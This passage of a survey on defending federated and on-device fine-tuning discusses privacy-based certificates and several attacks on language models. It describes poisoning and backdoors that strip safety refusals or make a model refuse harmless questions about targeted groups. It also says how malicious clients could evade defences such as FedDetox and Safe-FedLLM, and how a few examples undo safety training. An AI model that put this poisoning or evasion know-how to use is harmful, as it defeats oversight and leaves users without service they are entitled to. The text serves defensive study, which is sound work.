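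To estimate the averages, Xie and colleagues repeated the training 1,000 times. For the guarantee to apply to actual answers, an operator would have to train many models and average their confidences, and each model uses up more of the privacy budget. On a photograph task, certifying predictions against four attackers with 80% statistical confidence took a total budget of 10.15. That budget offers little privacy because it allows probabilities to change by a factor of more than 25,000.

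### Why more privacy can certify less

A smaller privacy budget $\varepsilon$ can raise or lower the number of attackers the certificate covers. Because $\varepsilon$ is in the formula's denominator, halving the budget to 0.25 in the example would raise the number from two to five if the confidences stayed the same. But stronger privacy requires more noise, which lowers the model's confidence in its answers. If the confidences fell to 0.5 and 0.4, the limit would be 0.45 and the certificate wouldn't cover even one attacker.

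Xie and colleagues found this trade-off on all three of their main tasks. The budget that certified the most attackers was about 0.63 for telling handwritten zeros from ones, 0.15 for telling aeroplanes from birds, and 0.22 for telling positive tweets from negative ones. At the best setting for digits, the model was 97% accurate and the certificate covered about four attackers among 200 clients. Even complete certainty in every answer wouldn't have raised that to five, because $\delta$ alone limits the number to 4.5 at that budget.

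These are easy tasks with only two possible answers, so four attackers is a modest result. The number also fell when clients' data differed, because the model was less confident.

More privacy always improves a second guarantee, which limits how well an attack can work on average. Suppose a measure of the attacker's failure, such as the model's error on the labels the attacker wants, is $J$ before the attack. Under pure privacy, $k$ attackers can't reduce its average below $e^{-k\varepsilon}J$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, two attackers can't reduce it below about 37% of $J$. In experiments, real attacks came close to this limit when there were few attackers, but fell far short of it when there were many.

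A privacy guarantee can also cover individual training examples instead of whole users, which may suit organisations that hold many people's records. But an example-level guarantee certifies far less against a malicious client. With a privacy budget of about 0.4 on digits, the user-level guarantee covered five attackers, who together held about 1,250 examples, while the example-level guarantee covered only about 12 poisoned examples. The example-level guarantee also assumes that clients run the training program correctly, so it doesn't apply to model poisoning.

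### What Google's privacy budget implies about attackers

Daly and colleagues report a privacy budget of 0.215 for a keyboard model trained with Google's 2026 system, compared with 0.641 under the old one. These are budgets for zero-concentrated differential privacy, not values of $\varepsilon$. In this variant of differential privacy, the budget for a group of $k$ users is $k^2$ times the budget for one user.

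A single published number with bell-curve noise is a useful comparison. It would have a budget of 0.215 if one user could shift it by 0.66 standard deviations of the noise, because the budget is half the square of that shift. A shift that small is hard to notice. Groups can do much more:

| Users acting together | Budget | Equivalent shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.215 | 0.66 |
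| 10 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 2,150 | 66 |
| 1,000 | 215,000 | 656 |

At 6.6 standard deviations, the results with and without the group hardly overlap, so the guarantee rules out very little. Shejwalkar and colleagues propose 0.01% as the practical ceiling for model poisoning, which is 1,000 out of 10 million phones. The budget therefore strongly protects one person's data but gives almost no guarantee against a coordinated attack of that size. Such an attack might still fail, but the privacy guarantee doesn't show that it would.

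### Following a shift through training

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, designed a certificate that needs only one training run. In each round, the server:

1. averages the clients' updates and applies them as usual
2. scales down the model itself if the length of its parameters exceeds a limit, $\rho$
3. adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every parameter and sends the noisy model to the clients

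After the last round, the server leaves out the noise in step 3. It makes 1,000 copies of the finished model, adds fresh noise to each, and takes a vote among their predictions for every input.

The proof compares a training run that includes an attack with one that doesn't. It assumes that the attackers all use poisoned data and enlarged updates in the same round and train honestly in every other round.

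The proof first bounds how far the attack can move the model in that round. The bound depends on the attackers' weight in the average, how much they enlarge their updates, how long they train, what share of their examples they poison, and how much they alter each one. This step assumes convexity, meaning roughly that the training error is shaped like a bowl. With a small enough learning rate, two models that take the same training step on the same data then can't move further apart, so only the poisoned examples add to the difference. Deep networks aren't convex, and a small difference between two of them can grow even on clean data.

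Next, the noise blurs the difference. Without noise, the attacked and unattacked runs would give two distinct models. With it, each run could have given any of a cloud of models, and the clouds overlap. If their centres are a distance $s$ apart, a standard measure of how easy they are to tell apart, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

$$\frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

From then on, both runs go through the same honest training. Processing two distributions in the same way can't make them easier to tell apart, so the divergence between them can't grow. In each later round, clipping and fresh noise shrink it to at most $2\Phi(\rho/\sigma)-1$ times its previous value, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

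Finally, the server checks the divergence against the vote among the noisy copies. If the top two labels have shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, the winner can't have changed as long as the divergence is at most

$$-\ln\left(1-(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2})^2\right)$$

For shares of 90% and 5%, this is 0.75. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the certificate then holds for a shift of up to 0.012 in the attacked round, even if later rounds don't reduce the divergence.

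In theory, enough honest rounds would make the model immune to a past attack of any size. In practice the reduction is tiny unless the noise is enormous:

| Limit on the model's length, divided by the noise in each parameter | Divergence left after 100 honest rounds, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 5 | over 99.99% |

A ratio of 3 means that the noise in each parameter is a third as large as the maximum length of the whole model, which would drown out anything a large model had learned. *FLCert* gives CRFL's default settings as a limit of 15 and noise of 0.01, a ratio of 1,500. *CRFL* found that more rounds of training didn't increase the largest backdoor it could certify. It attributes this to limited numerical precision, but at a ratio of 1,500 the reduction would be far too small to matter even if it were calculated exactly.

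*CRFL*'s experiments used only logistic regression, a one-layer model, on loan records and handwritten characters. This model satisfies the convexity assumption. The proof also needs a number for how strongly altered data can affect training, which *CRFL* could calculate only for this kind of model. Adding more noise let *CRFL* certify predictions against larger backdoors but lowered accuracy.

The certificate also covers only backdoors that stay within a limit on how much the attackers alter each poisoned example and enlarge their updates. *FLCert* argues that a single malicious client can void this guarantee, because the client can alter its data as much as it likes. By *FLCert*'s stricter standard, which requires a guarantee to hold against any attack, CRFL has a certified accuracy of zero against one malicious client. *CRFL* suggests that its method could extend to repeated attacks and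 to tail inputs, but doesn't test either.

### The price in accuracy

Voting and CRFL were the two certified defences that did worse than plain averaging when Shejwalkar and colleagues compared methods on small photographs:

| Method | Accuracy | Loss | Memory needed on each client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6% | – | one model |
| Voting (Cao, Jia and Gong) | 74.2% | 12.4 points | many models |
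| CRFL | 64.1% | 22.5 points | many models |

These are ordinary accuracies, so the share of photographs with a useful certificate would be even lower. Voting nearly doubles the error rate, from 13.4% to 25.8%.

In the same group's simulations, model poisoning through 0.01% of clients cut the accuracy of plain averaging on photographs by only 3.7 points. An operator who cares only about overall accuracy, and who keeps the best version of the model as in those simulations, would lose more accuracy from a certified method than from the attack. Certification makes more sense when a single wrong answer is very costly, or when the main concern is backdoors, which the simulations didn't test.

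The loss also depends heavily on the task. Voting worked well on digits because a model can learn to read them from a few hundred examples. Learning to classify photographs takes far more data than small groups of clients have.

### Certificates for fine-tuned language models

A classifier chooses one label from a short list, but a language model writes a long answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Changing one token can change everything after it. Many changes in wording are also harmless, so a guarantee that no word will change is stricter than most people need.

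*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) certifies two properties. Stability means that an attacker can't change the answer at all, and validity means that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. In one of the paper's examples, it doesn't matter whether advice on cleaning a counter begins with "You" or "To", but it matters a great deal whether the advice is to mix bleach with ammonia.

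One method divides the fine-tuning data into separate parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote on every token. It assumes that one poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of the model trained on that part. Suppose 100 models vote on the next word, with 60 for "water", 35 for "vinegar" and 5 for "ammonia". An attacker who only wants to change the word needs to control 13 models, enough to make "vinegar" win by 48 to 47. To make "ammonia" win, the attacker needs 29. Switching 27 votes from "water" and two from "vinegar" leaves both with 33 and gives "ammonia" 34. Fewer would not be enough, because both leading words have to fall below "ammonia". In this example, the vote therefore protects much better against the harmful answer than against a change in wording.

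To certify a longer passage, the method must account for how each token affects the next. Ghitu and Wicker certified that attackers who changed up to 0.5% of the training data couldn't make an AI agent issue certain harmful commands to other software. In another test, they certified over 90% of outputs as valid against nine poisoned examples, for stretches of 20 or more tokens. For models trained on people's preferences between answers, they certified that eight tokens in a row wouldn't change. Models trained to imitate example answers were considerably more stable.

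The voting also reduced the success of actual backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. But every model has to run for every token, which makes answers slow. Fine-tuning only part of each model reduces the delay but weakens the guarantee.

Ghitu and Wicker cite other recent certificates with different aims. One from 2025 covers backdoors in text classifiers, and another covers poisoning in models that learn continuously, including from human feedback.

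The guarantees for generated text are stated in terms of poisoned examples, not malicious clients, so they don't apply directly to federated fine-tuning. If 100 organisations contribute equal amounts of data, each supplies 1% of it, twice the 0.5% in the test of agents. One organisation's examples could also end up in many parts of the data and give it control of many models. The proof assumes that the attacker only changes data, so it doesn't cover a client that writes its own update. It also doesn't cover a backdoor in the original model that every voting model starts from, which could affect all the votes at once.

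## Protecting a language model's safety training in federated tuning

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, and joint tuning by many clients can undo it. The damage is easy to miss, because a model can stop refusing while still answering everyday questions as well as before.

Clients that tune a language model together usually train low-rank adapters. Their tasks can vary widely, with one organisation training on programming questions and another on medical advice, and this variation weakens robust aggregation rules.

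### Training on harmful answers

In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) were the first to show that malicious clients can weaken a jointly tuned model's refusals. They simulated ten clients with 500 examples each. Seven honest clients trained on real chatbot conversations from the LMSYS-Chat and WildChat collections. Three malicious clients trained on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, taken from the public safety dataset BeaverTails or from another language model. The malicious clients otherwise followed the training procedure, so this was data poisoning. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked three clients at random and averaged their adapters for Llama2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model.

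A second language model then judged the tuned model's answers to AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The shares of safe answers were:

| Honest data | Harmful data | No attack | Attack, plain average | Attack, best of six other rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 66.2% | 26.0% | 27.9% |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 43.3% | 12.3% | 14.0% |
| LMSYS-Chat | Model-written | 66.2% | 11.4% | 16.7% |
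| WildChat | Model-written | 43.3% | 5.8% | 10.2% |

The helpfulness score hardly changed with LMSYS-Chat, staying at 4.19 or falling to 4.14. With WildChat, it fell from 4.75 to 4.54 or 4.40.

The scores without an attack are low because Llama2-7B is the version without safety training. Most of its refusals probably came from the honest clients' conversations. The experiment therefore shows that malicious clients can outweigh the safety examples in honest data, but not that they can remove existing safety training.

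The six other aggregation rules included the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. One of them improved safety by up to 15 points on a simpler measure based only on refusal phrases, but the model was still far less safe than without an attack.

Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to a similarity between honest and harmful examples, which both mostly teach a model to answer directly and in detail. When they compared the directions of ten clients' updates, the malicious updates didn't form a separate group. Krum gave zero weight to two honest clients.

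Using only three clients per round also put these rules at a disadvantage. Attackers were in the majority in about 18% of rounds, and Krum had too few updates to tolerate even one attacker. But robust rules also failed in later experiments where all ten clients took part in every round, so the small rounds don't fully explain the failures.

### Safety training after aggregation

Instead of looking for malicious clients, the server can repair the finished model. Ye and colleagues trained the combined adapter for another 500 steps on 1,000 examples, which mixed refusals of harmful requests with helpful answers to ordinary ones. They tried three sources for these examples:

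| Honest and harmful data | Before repair | Existing dataset | Written by the tuned model itself | Written by another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | 26.0% | 44.2% | 72.9% | 84.2% |
| WildChat, BeaverTails | 12.3% | 17.5% | 57.7% | 82.1% |
| LMSYS-Chat, model-written | 11.4% | 34.3% | 72.7% | 83.1% |
| WildChat, model-written | 5.8% | 13.3% | 62.1% | 72.5% |

The best repair made the model safer than it would have been without an attack, because training on the honest conversations had taught it to refuse only some of the time. Helpfulness fell by at most 0.27 points when the repair used examples from another model, and by up to 0.41 when it used the tuned model's own examples. With 50 and 100 clients, 30% of them malicious, the repair also raised the share of safe answers from around 10% to over 80%.

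In the tests with model-written harmful data, the attack and the repair drew on the same generated requests, which probably made the repair easier. But the repair worked just as well in the tests with BeaverTails, so this overlap doesn't explain its success.

The method is compatible with secure aggregation because the server needs only the combined model. It is unclear whether the repair would remove a backdoor that makes the model give harmful answers only after a secret phrase. Ye and colleagues didn't test one, and a server that doesn't know the phrase can't include it in the repair examples.

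### Making a model refuse harmless questions

Attackers can also do harm by making a model refuse too much. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, trained models to refuse ordinary questions about a chosen group or topic while answering the same questions about others. In tests outside federated learning, with 1% of the tuning data poisoned, a medical chatbot refused 23% of questions from patients who gave their ethnicity as South Asian, and a recruitment tool rejected 27% of suitable applicants from one university, compared with 2% when the same CVs named a different one.

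The federated experiments used Llama2-7B and ten clients, all of which took part in each of 30 rounds. Safety examples made up 3% of the honest clients' data. With one malicious client, the model refused 59% of questions on the targeted topics when that client poisoned its training data, and 66% when it also altered its training objective. These are averages over four targets: men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers.

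With two malicious clients and the Democratic Party as the target, existing defences made little difference:

| Defence | Refusals on the topic, data poisoning | Refusals on the topic, model poisoning | Safe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 98% | 90–92.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 92% | 96% | 89–91% |
| FreqFed | 94% | 97% | 89.5–91% |
| Mesas | 93% | 96% | 87–90% |
| AlignIns | 91% | 94% | 85–88% |

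FreqFed groups updates by their broad patterns, and Mesas applies a series of statistical tests to them. AlignIns worked well against image backdoors in its designers' experiments, but here it stopped almost nothing. The safety scores stayed high throughout, so an operator who tested only harmful requests would have thought the model was fine.

Al Mamun and colleagues argue that the attack is hard to detect because the model already knows how to refuse. Suppose it refuses a question with probability $p$ and the attacker wants probability $\alpha$. The smallest change in its distribution of answers, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

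$$\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{p}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p}$$

Raising a model's refusal rate from 1% to 90% requires a KL divergence of at least 3.8 nats from the original model. If an attacker wants 90% of answers to be of a kind the model originally gave once in a million times, the minimum is 12.1 nats. Changing the wording within those answers would add to this.

The formula measures changes in the model's answers, not its parameters, but the experiment suggests that malicious updates change the parameters only slightly too. The malicious updates were closer to the previous global model than the honest ones were. This distance is the length of the update, so clipping at a typical honest length would have left the malicious updates unchanged.

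Further tuning weakened the refusals without removing them. In a test outside federated learning, the model still refused 19–27% of questions on the targeted topics after 150 passes over 1,000 harmless examples about cricket. Al Mamun and colleagues also worry that if a server without access to the clients' data tried to remove the refusals by further tuning, the model could lose what it learned from honest clients.

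### Filtering harmful examples on the device

Clients may train on harmful text without meaning to, for example because it appears in private messages. *FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for such text that can run on a phone. The filter is a 25-million-parameter model trained to imitate Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe.

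Before training, the filter checks the request in each example. If a request looks unsafe, the client pairs it with a standard refusal as the preferred answer and keeps the original answer as the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from such pairs, then makes the refusal more likely relative to the harmful answer.

Zhu and colleagues tested the filter on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. The test used ten clients, two per round, and 40% of their data was harmful.

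| Measure | Original model | No filter | With FedDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench requests that succeeded | 10.8% | 30.8% | 14.0% |
| Unsafe requests answered in full, second test set | 24.0% | 44.0% | 25.0% |
| Requests that succeeded after automated rewording | 67.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% |
| Score on a test of truthfulness | 46.9% | 33.9% | 38.9% |

When the filter discarded unsafe examples instead of replacing their harmful answers, 25.6% of AdvBench requests still succeeded. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of examples showing the model what to refuse. Harmful examples that the filter missed could also have contributed, since refusal examples would have helped offset them.

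The filter didn't make the model much more cautious. The filtered model fully answered 94.4% of safe requests that resembled unsafe ones, compared with 92.8% for the original model. But the filtered model regained less than half of the truthfulness it had lost to bad data.

### Finding poisoned examples through their gradients

A filter for harmful requests won't detect a backdoor in ordinary questions. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, considered attackers who supply poisoned examples to honest organisations, perhaps through a shared data source. Every client may then have some poisoned data, so no client stands out and rules that reject unusual updates are of little use.

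ProtegoFed runs once, before training:

1. Each client calculates a gradient for every example, using a small part of the adapter in the model's last layer. The gradient shows how that example would change the adapter.
2. The client converts the gradients into frequencies, using the same kind of transform as JPEG images, and groups similar examples together.
3. It sends the server the centre of its largest group. The server groups these centres and sends the centre of the largest group back to everyone.
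4. Each client groups its examples again with this shared centre included, and trains only on the group that contains it.

The method relies on backdoors being simpler patterns than ordinary question answering. A backdoor teaches a model to give the same output for many different inputs, and this pattern tends to show up in the low frequencies. The shared centre helps clients whose own data is mostly poisoned, because relying on their largest group would select the wrong one.

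In the main tests, 25 clients tuned a model to answer questions, and 10% of each client's examples were poisoned to make the model add a malicious link when a trigger appeared. Across four datasets and four kinds of trigger, ProtegoFed found 92–100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the attack success rate to zero. Without a defence, the rate was between 21% and 99.9%. When there were no poisoned examples, ProtegoFed reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

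These tests didn't cover attacks that make a model stop refusing harmful requests. In the attack by Ye and colleagues, each harmful request has a different answer, so the examples may lack the simple pattern that ProtegoFed detects.

### Classifying adapter updates

Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, report that a simple classifier can recognise malicious clients from their adapter updates. Before federated training, the operator simulates honest and malicious clients and labels their updates. The classifier takes the changes to the matrix $B$ in the model's first layer, scales them to length 1 to get a vector $\tilde{x}$, and calculates

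$$s=\sigma(a^{\top}\tilde{x}+c)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Training on the labelled updates sets the weights $a$ and the constant $c$. An update with a high score gets less weight in the average, and the server skips a round if nearly all the updates look malicious.

One version scores each client's final update. Another has each client train a separate adapter, which isn't part of the shared model, and scores that. The adapter gives a steadier signal because it doesn't change as the shared model changes.

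The tests used the same datasets as Ye and colleagues, with three malicious clients out of ten and three clients per round. The table gives the range of safe answers across the four combinations of data:

| Method | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 52.7–75.8% | 95.0–96.7% |
| Plain average | 5.8–14.8% | 26.4–44.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 5.2–11.4% | 30.4–48.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 4.4–20.6% | 56.2–61.0% |
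| FLAME | 5.6–18.5% | 61.2–69.2% |
| Safe-FedLLM, final updates | 54.8–78.1% | 56.7–95.8% |
| Safe-FedLLM, separate adapter | 51.4–79.0% | 96.0–96.9% |

The separate adapter almost completely restored the model's safety. Scoring final updates worked about as well on Llama but less consistently on Qwen.

Tao and colleagues acknowledge several practical limits. All clients must start with the same random adapter values as the simulated ones, and each new model needs its own classifier. The version that scores final updates becomes less precise as training proceeds, so they fixed each client's weight after round 20. A client that starts behaving differently after that keeps the same weight.

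### Can a server tell malicious updates apart?

Ye and colleagues argue that malicious and honest updates are too similar to separate, but Tao and colleagues separated them with one of the simplest classifiers. Their findings probably differ because the two methods start with different information.

Suppose updates have 10,000 entries, each of which varies independently between clients with a standard deviation of 1. Malicious updates vary in the same way but are higher by 5 in one entry. Two honest updates are typically about 141.4 apart, and an honest and a malicious one are about 141.5 apart, a difference too small for Krum to use. But a classifier that has learned from labelled examples which entry to check would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

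The aggregation rules in both studies used no labelled examples. They failed on Llama3.1-8B in Tao and colleagues' experiments too, which supports Ye and colleagues' explanation. Several of the same rules worked fairly well on Qwen2.5-7B, so how clearly malicious updates stand out also depends on the model.

Timing may also matter. Ye and colleagues compared updates in round 100, while Tao and colleagues trained their classifier on the first ten rounds and found that its precision declined later.

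The classifier's labelled examples are also its main weakness. The harmful examples in its training and test data were different but came from the same two collections. A real attacker might use data the operator hadn't anticipated. The results therefore show that adapter updates contain enough information to recognise a familiar attack, but not that they contain enough to recognise malicious clients in general.

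### Looking for clients that agree too much

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses similarity between clients' updates as a signal, which doesn't require labelled examples. Malicious clients that work together have the same goal, so their updates may resemble each other more than honest updates do.

The server links any two clients whose updates have a cosine above 0.8, which means they point in nearly the same direction. In the resulting network, it describes each client by how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to all the others. It then looks for a group of clients with similar descriptions that includes more than half of all clients, and ignores the clients outside that group.

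In one example with ten clients, the four malicious clients were all linked to one another, and the six honest clients had no links. The honest updates were all different, so a method that compared them directly might not have found a group. But the honest clients all had the same position in the network, so they were easy to recognise as the majority.

Chen and colleagues tested FedGraph with four malicious clients out of ten, all taking part in every round. They used five kinds of trigger and several goals, including harmful answers and refusal of ordinary questions. The attack success rates with the trigger present were:

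| Model | Harmful answers, plain average | Harmful answers, FedGraph | Refusals, plain average | Refusals, FedGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 43–57% | 1–21% | 40–91% | 0–18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28–38% | 0% | 36–85% | 0–7% |
| Mistral-7B | 38–46% | 0–18% | 21–41% | 0–5% |

According to the paper's abstract, FedGraph consistently reduces attack success to below 10%, but several of these results are above 10%. On Llama2-7B-Chat, which already had safety training, the attacks made the model answer harmful requests about as often without the trigger as with it. Malicious clients can therefore undo existing safety training as well as prevent new safety training from working.

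FreqFed hardly helped against harmful answers on that model, with attack success rates of 38–53%. Al Mamun and colleagues say that existing defences stopped such attacks in their setting, but they don't give figures. Their setting had two malicious clients instead of four, which may explain some of the difference.

For one task on Llama2-7B-Chat, FedGraph identified 95.5% of malicious updates and wrongly rejected 2.3% of honest ones. When clients' data differed most, it identified 85.3% overall, but only 56.3% for one of the five triggers. The clients' texts differed in length, not subject, so these tests may understate the variety among real organisations. FedGraph could also mistake a few hospitals with similar records for a coordinated group.

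FedGraph relies on malicious clients resembling one another, which they did not in the comparison by Ye and colleagues. Those clients had harmful examples from two different collections and no common trigger, whereas the attackers in the FedGraph tests shared a trigger and a goal. A single malicious client would also have no other attacker to resemble.

The evidence that FedGraph preserves ordinary performance is also weak. It relies on perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was about 256,000 with plain averaging and 353 with FedGraph. A model that picked every token at random would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is at most about 152,000 for these models. Either the tuned models had largely stopped working or the measurement was faulty.

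### What a malicious client can bypass

A defence that runs on a client protects against bad data only if the client cooperates. Developers also need to test a defence against attackers who know how it works, because they can adjust their data or updates to evade it.

| Defence | Where it runs | Can a malicious client avoid it? | Test with an attacker who knew of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training after aggregation | Server | No | None |
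| FedDetox | Client | Yes, by skipping the filter | None |
| ProtegoFed | Client, with help from the server | Yes, for its own data | One, with a weak attack |
| Safe-FedLLM, final updates | Server | Not by skipping it | None |
| Safe-FedLLM, separate adapter | Server, using an adapter that the client trains | Yes, by training that adapter on harmless data | None |
| FedGraph | Server | Not by skipping it | Main tests used existing attacks |

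The best-performing version of Safe-FedLLM is therefore easier to evade than the version that scores final updates. Its near-perfect results assume that malicious clients train the separate adapter on the same harmful data as the shared one. The other version's results are a better guide to how the method would fare against a client that cheats, because the server scores the update it actually uses.

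Zhao and colleagues tested ProtegoFed against an informed attacker by giving one trigger four different outputs, to make the poisoned examples look more like ordinary ones. ProtegoFed then found only 62% of the poisoned examples. But the attack worked on just 0.75% of inputs even without a defence, so the test doesn't show how well ProtegoFed would handle a more effective attack.

Another test added malicious clients that skipped the filtering and sent false centres to the server. Honest clients still found over 99% of their poisoned examples. But when 40% of clients were malicious, their updates gave the backdoor a success rate of 40.3%. Adding FreqFed on the server reduced this to zero. FreqFed without the filtering left it at about 98%, because the honest clients' data was poisoned too. Filtering data and checking updates can therefore work much better together than either does alone.

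Secure aggregation limits these combinations. FreqFed, FedGraph and Safe-FedLLM all need individual updates, so an operator who can see only the sum would have to run them inside trusted hardware. Safety training after aggregation and FedDetox don't need individual updates. They also work well together, because FedDetox's filter reduces accidental harm from honest clients, and the server's training still applies if malicious clients skip the filter.

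Neither FedDetox nor more safety training is suited to the attack that makes a model refuse a harmless topic. FedDetox screens for unsafe requests, so harmless questions paired with refusals would pass. More safety training teaches a model to refuse, which doesn't help it resume answering. FedGraph did reduce refusals that depended on a trigger, but the attack by Al Mamun and colleagues needed neither a trigger nor a second malicious client. An operator can look for this damage by asking the same question about different groups and comparing refusal rates, but this finds it only if the targeted group is among those tested.

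## Limiting change on a single device

When a phone tunes its own copy of a model, no updates from other clients dilute a bad one. If an outsider supplies 16 of the phone's 1,600 training examples, that is 1% of its training data. In a federated round with 6,500 such phones, the same 16 examples would be about 0.00015% of the training data.

The operator may also never see the result. Wang, Mathews and colleagues explain in *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* (2019) that a server can't test a keyboard model personalised on a phone, because the test data stays on the phone. Daly and colleagues noted in 2024 that even the work clients do for a federated system can be hard to verify. But the harm usually stays on one device, unless the device sends updates to a shared model or the owner passes on the tuned copy.

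### Who might change the model

Sometimes the device's owner wants the change, for example to make a model answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. The owner chooses the training data and may also be able to alter the training program.

An outsider can also get text into the training data by sending the owner messages or files, but can't alter the program and usually can't see the result. A keyboard that learns only from its owner's typing is hardly exposed to this, but an assistant that learns from incoming email is. Poisoning a small share of the data can be enough. Al Mamun and colleagues biased a medical chatbot by poisoning 1% of its data.

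In the remaining case, nobody intends any harm. The owner's data is harmless, but training on it weakens the model's refusals by accident.

### How little training it takes

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured all of this on two chatbots that already had safety training. They tuned each one, then gave it 330 harmful requests and counted the answers that another model, GPT-4, rated as harmful as possible:

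| Tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples that encourage obedience, with no harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a harmless set of instructions and answers | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another harmless set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

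The starting rates vary because each test gave the model different standing instructions. The figures for the obedience examples are the highest across several training lengths.

None of the moderation tools that Qi and colleagues tried flagged the obedience examples, so screening messages for harmful content wouldn't reliably stop an outsider. But the test requests followed the same special format as those examples. An outsider who only sends messages wouldn't control how the owner phrases requests, so the test results probably overstate the danger from such an outsider.

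Newer models have the same problem with harmless data. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tuned eight open models on 1,600 harmless examples at a time, mostly with rank-16 adapters. They then measured the share of 288 harmful requests that each model answered. These are the results for four of the models, over several datasets and random seeds:

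| Model | Before tuning | Adapter, instruction data | Adapter, maths or medical questions | All parameters, instruction data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 0.3–1.4% | 54–84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23–34% | 1.4–3.8% | 41–71% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46–92% | 22–28% | not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13–22% | 0.3–1.0% | not tested |

The instruction data, which consisted of Alpaca, Dolly and a set of programming tasks, did far more damage than the maths and medical questions. However, the maths questions raised the rate by 23–35 points in one other model, OLMo-2-13B. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites earlier work in which lists, bullet points and mathematical formats did the most damage. An operator therefore can't tell whether a dataset is safe from its subject alone.

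Stopping training early helps only partly. In the runs that weakened refusals, the harmful-answer rate typically rose by 22 points, and 9 of those came within the first 200 examples.

Cao and colleagues also examined how the training had changed the models internally. They built simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether a request was harmful, then applied them unchanged to the tuned versions. The classifiers still worked almost perfectly on activity at the end of the request. Just before the answer began, however, the activity for harmful requests had become more like that for harmless ones, and this shift was largest in the models that refused least. The tuned models therefore still carried the information needed to recognise a harmful request, but it led to a refusal less often.

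*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested whether pruning a model (removing selected parameters) before tuning it on harmless data makes it less harmful afterward. After one pass through the Dolly dataset, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.30 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, while a pruned version scored 0.04. The benefit was smaller for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which scored 0.22 without pruning and 0.15 with it.

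Someone deliberately trying to remove refusals needs even less data. Microsoft (2026) reported that training GPT-OSS-20B on a single, fairly mild prompt made it more permissive in every category of a standard safety test.

### Penalising distance from the original parameters

Published methods for limiting local tuning differ in whether they act on the model's parameters or its answers:

| Method | What it limits | Where the limit applies |
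|---|---|---|
| Distance penalty | Parameters | Every trainable parameter |
| Divergence penalty | Answers | Inputs in the tuning data |
| Mixing in other examples | Answers | Inputs similar to the added examples |
| Removable adapter | Which parameters change | The frozen original model |
| Test before use | Answers | The test inputs |

A distance penalty makes training balance two aims, fitting the local data and staying close to a reference model. Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, have device $k$ look for the parameters $v_k$ that minimise

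$$F_k(v_k)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|v_k-w^*\|^2$$

$F_k$ is the model's error on the device's own data, and $w^*$ is the global model. A device that tunes its model alone can use the original model as $w^*$. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. When $\lambda$ is zero, the device ignores $w^*$, and as $\lambda$ grows, the tuned model approaches $w^*$.

Li and colleagues designed Ditto to personalise models and to protect devices from a corrupted global model. A small $\lambda$ helps protect a device because it lets the device's model move away from the corrupted one, but an operator who wants to preserve safety training needs a large $\lambda$.

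Suppose the toy keyboard's original parameters are (1.2, 0.5) and one owner's data pulls them towards (−1.0, 3.0), with an error equal to half the squared distance from that point. Without a penalty, the model moves all the way. With $\lambda=1$ it moves halfway, to (0.1, 1.75). With $\lambda=9$ it moves a tenth of the way, to (0.98, 0.75), and the keyboard still makes the replacement for the input (1, −1).

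But the penalty sets no maximum on how far the model can move. If the data pulled ten times as far in the same direction, the model would end up at (−1.0, 3.0) even with $\lambda=9$. Clipping, by contrast, limits an update's length whatever the data contains.

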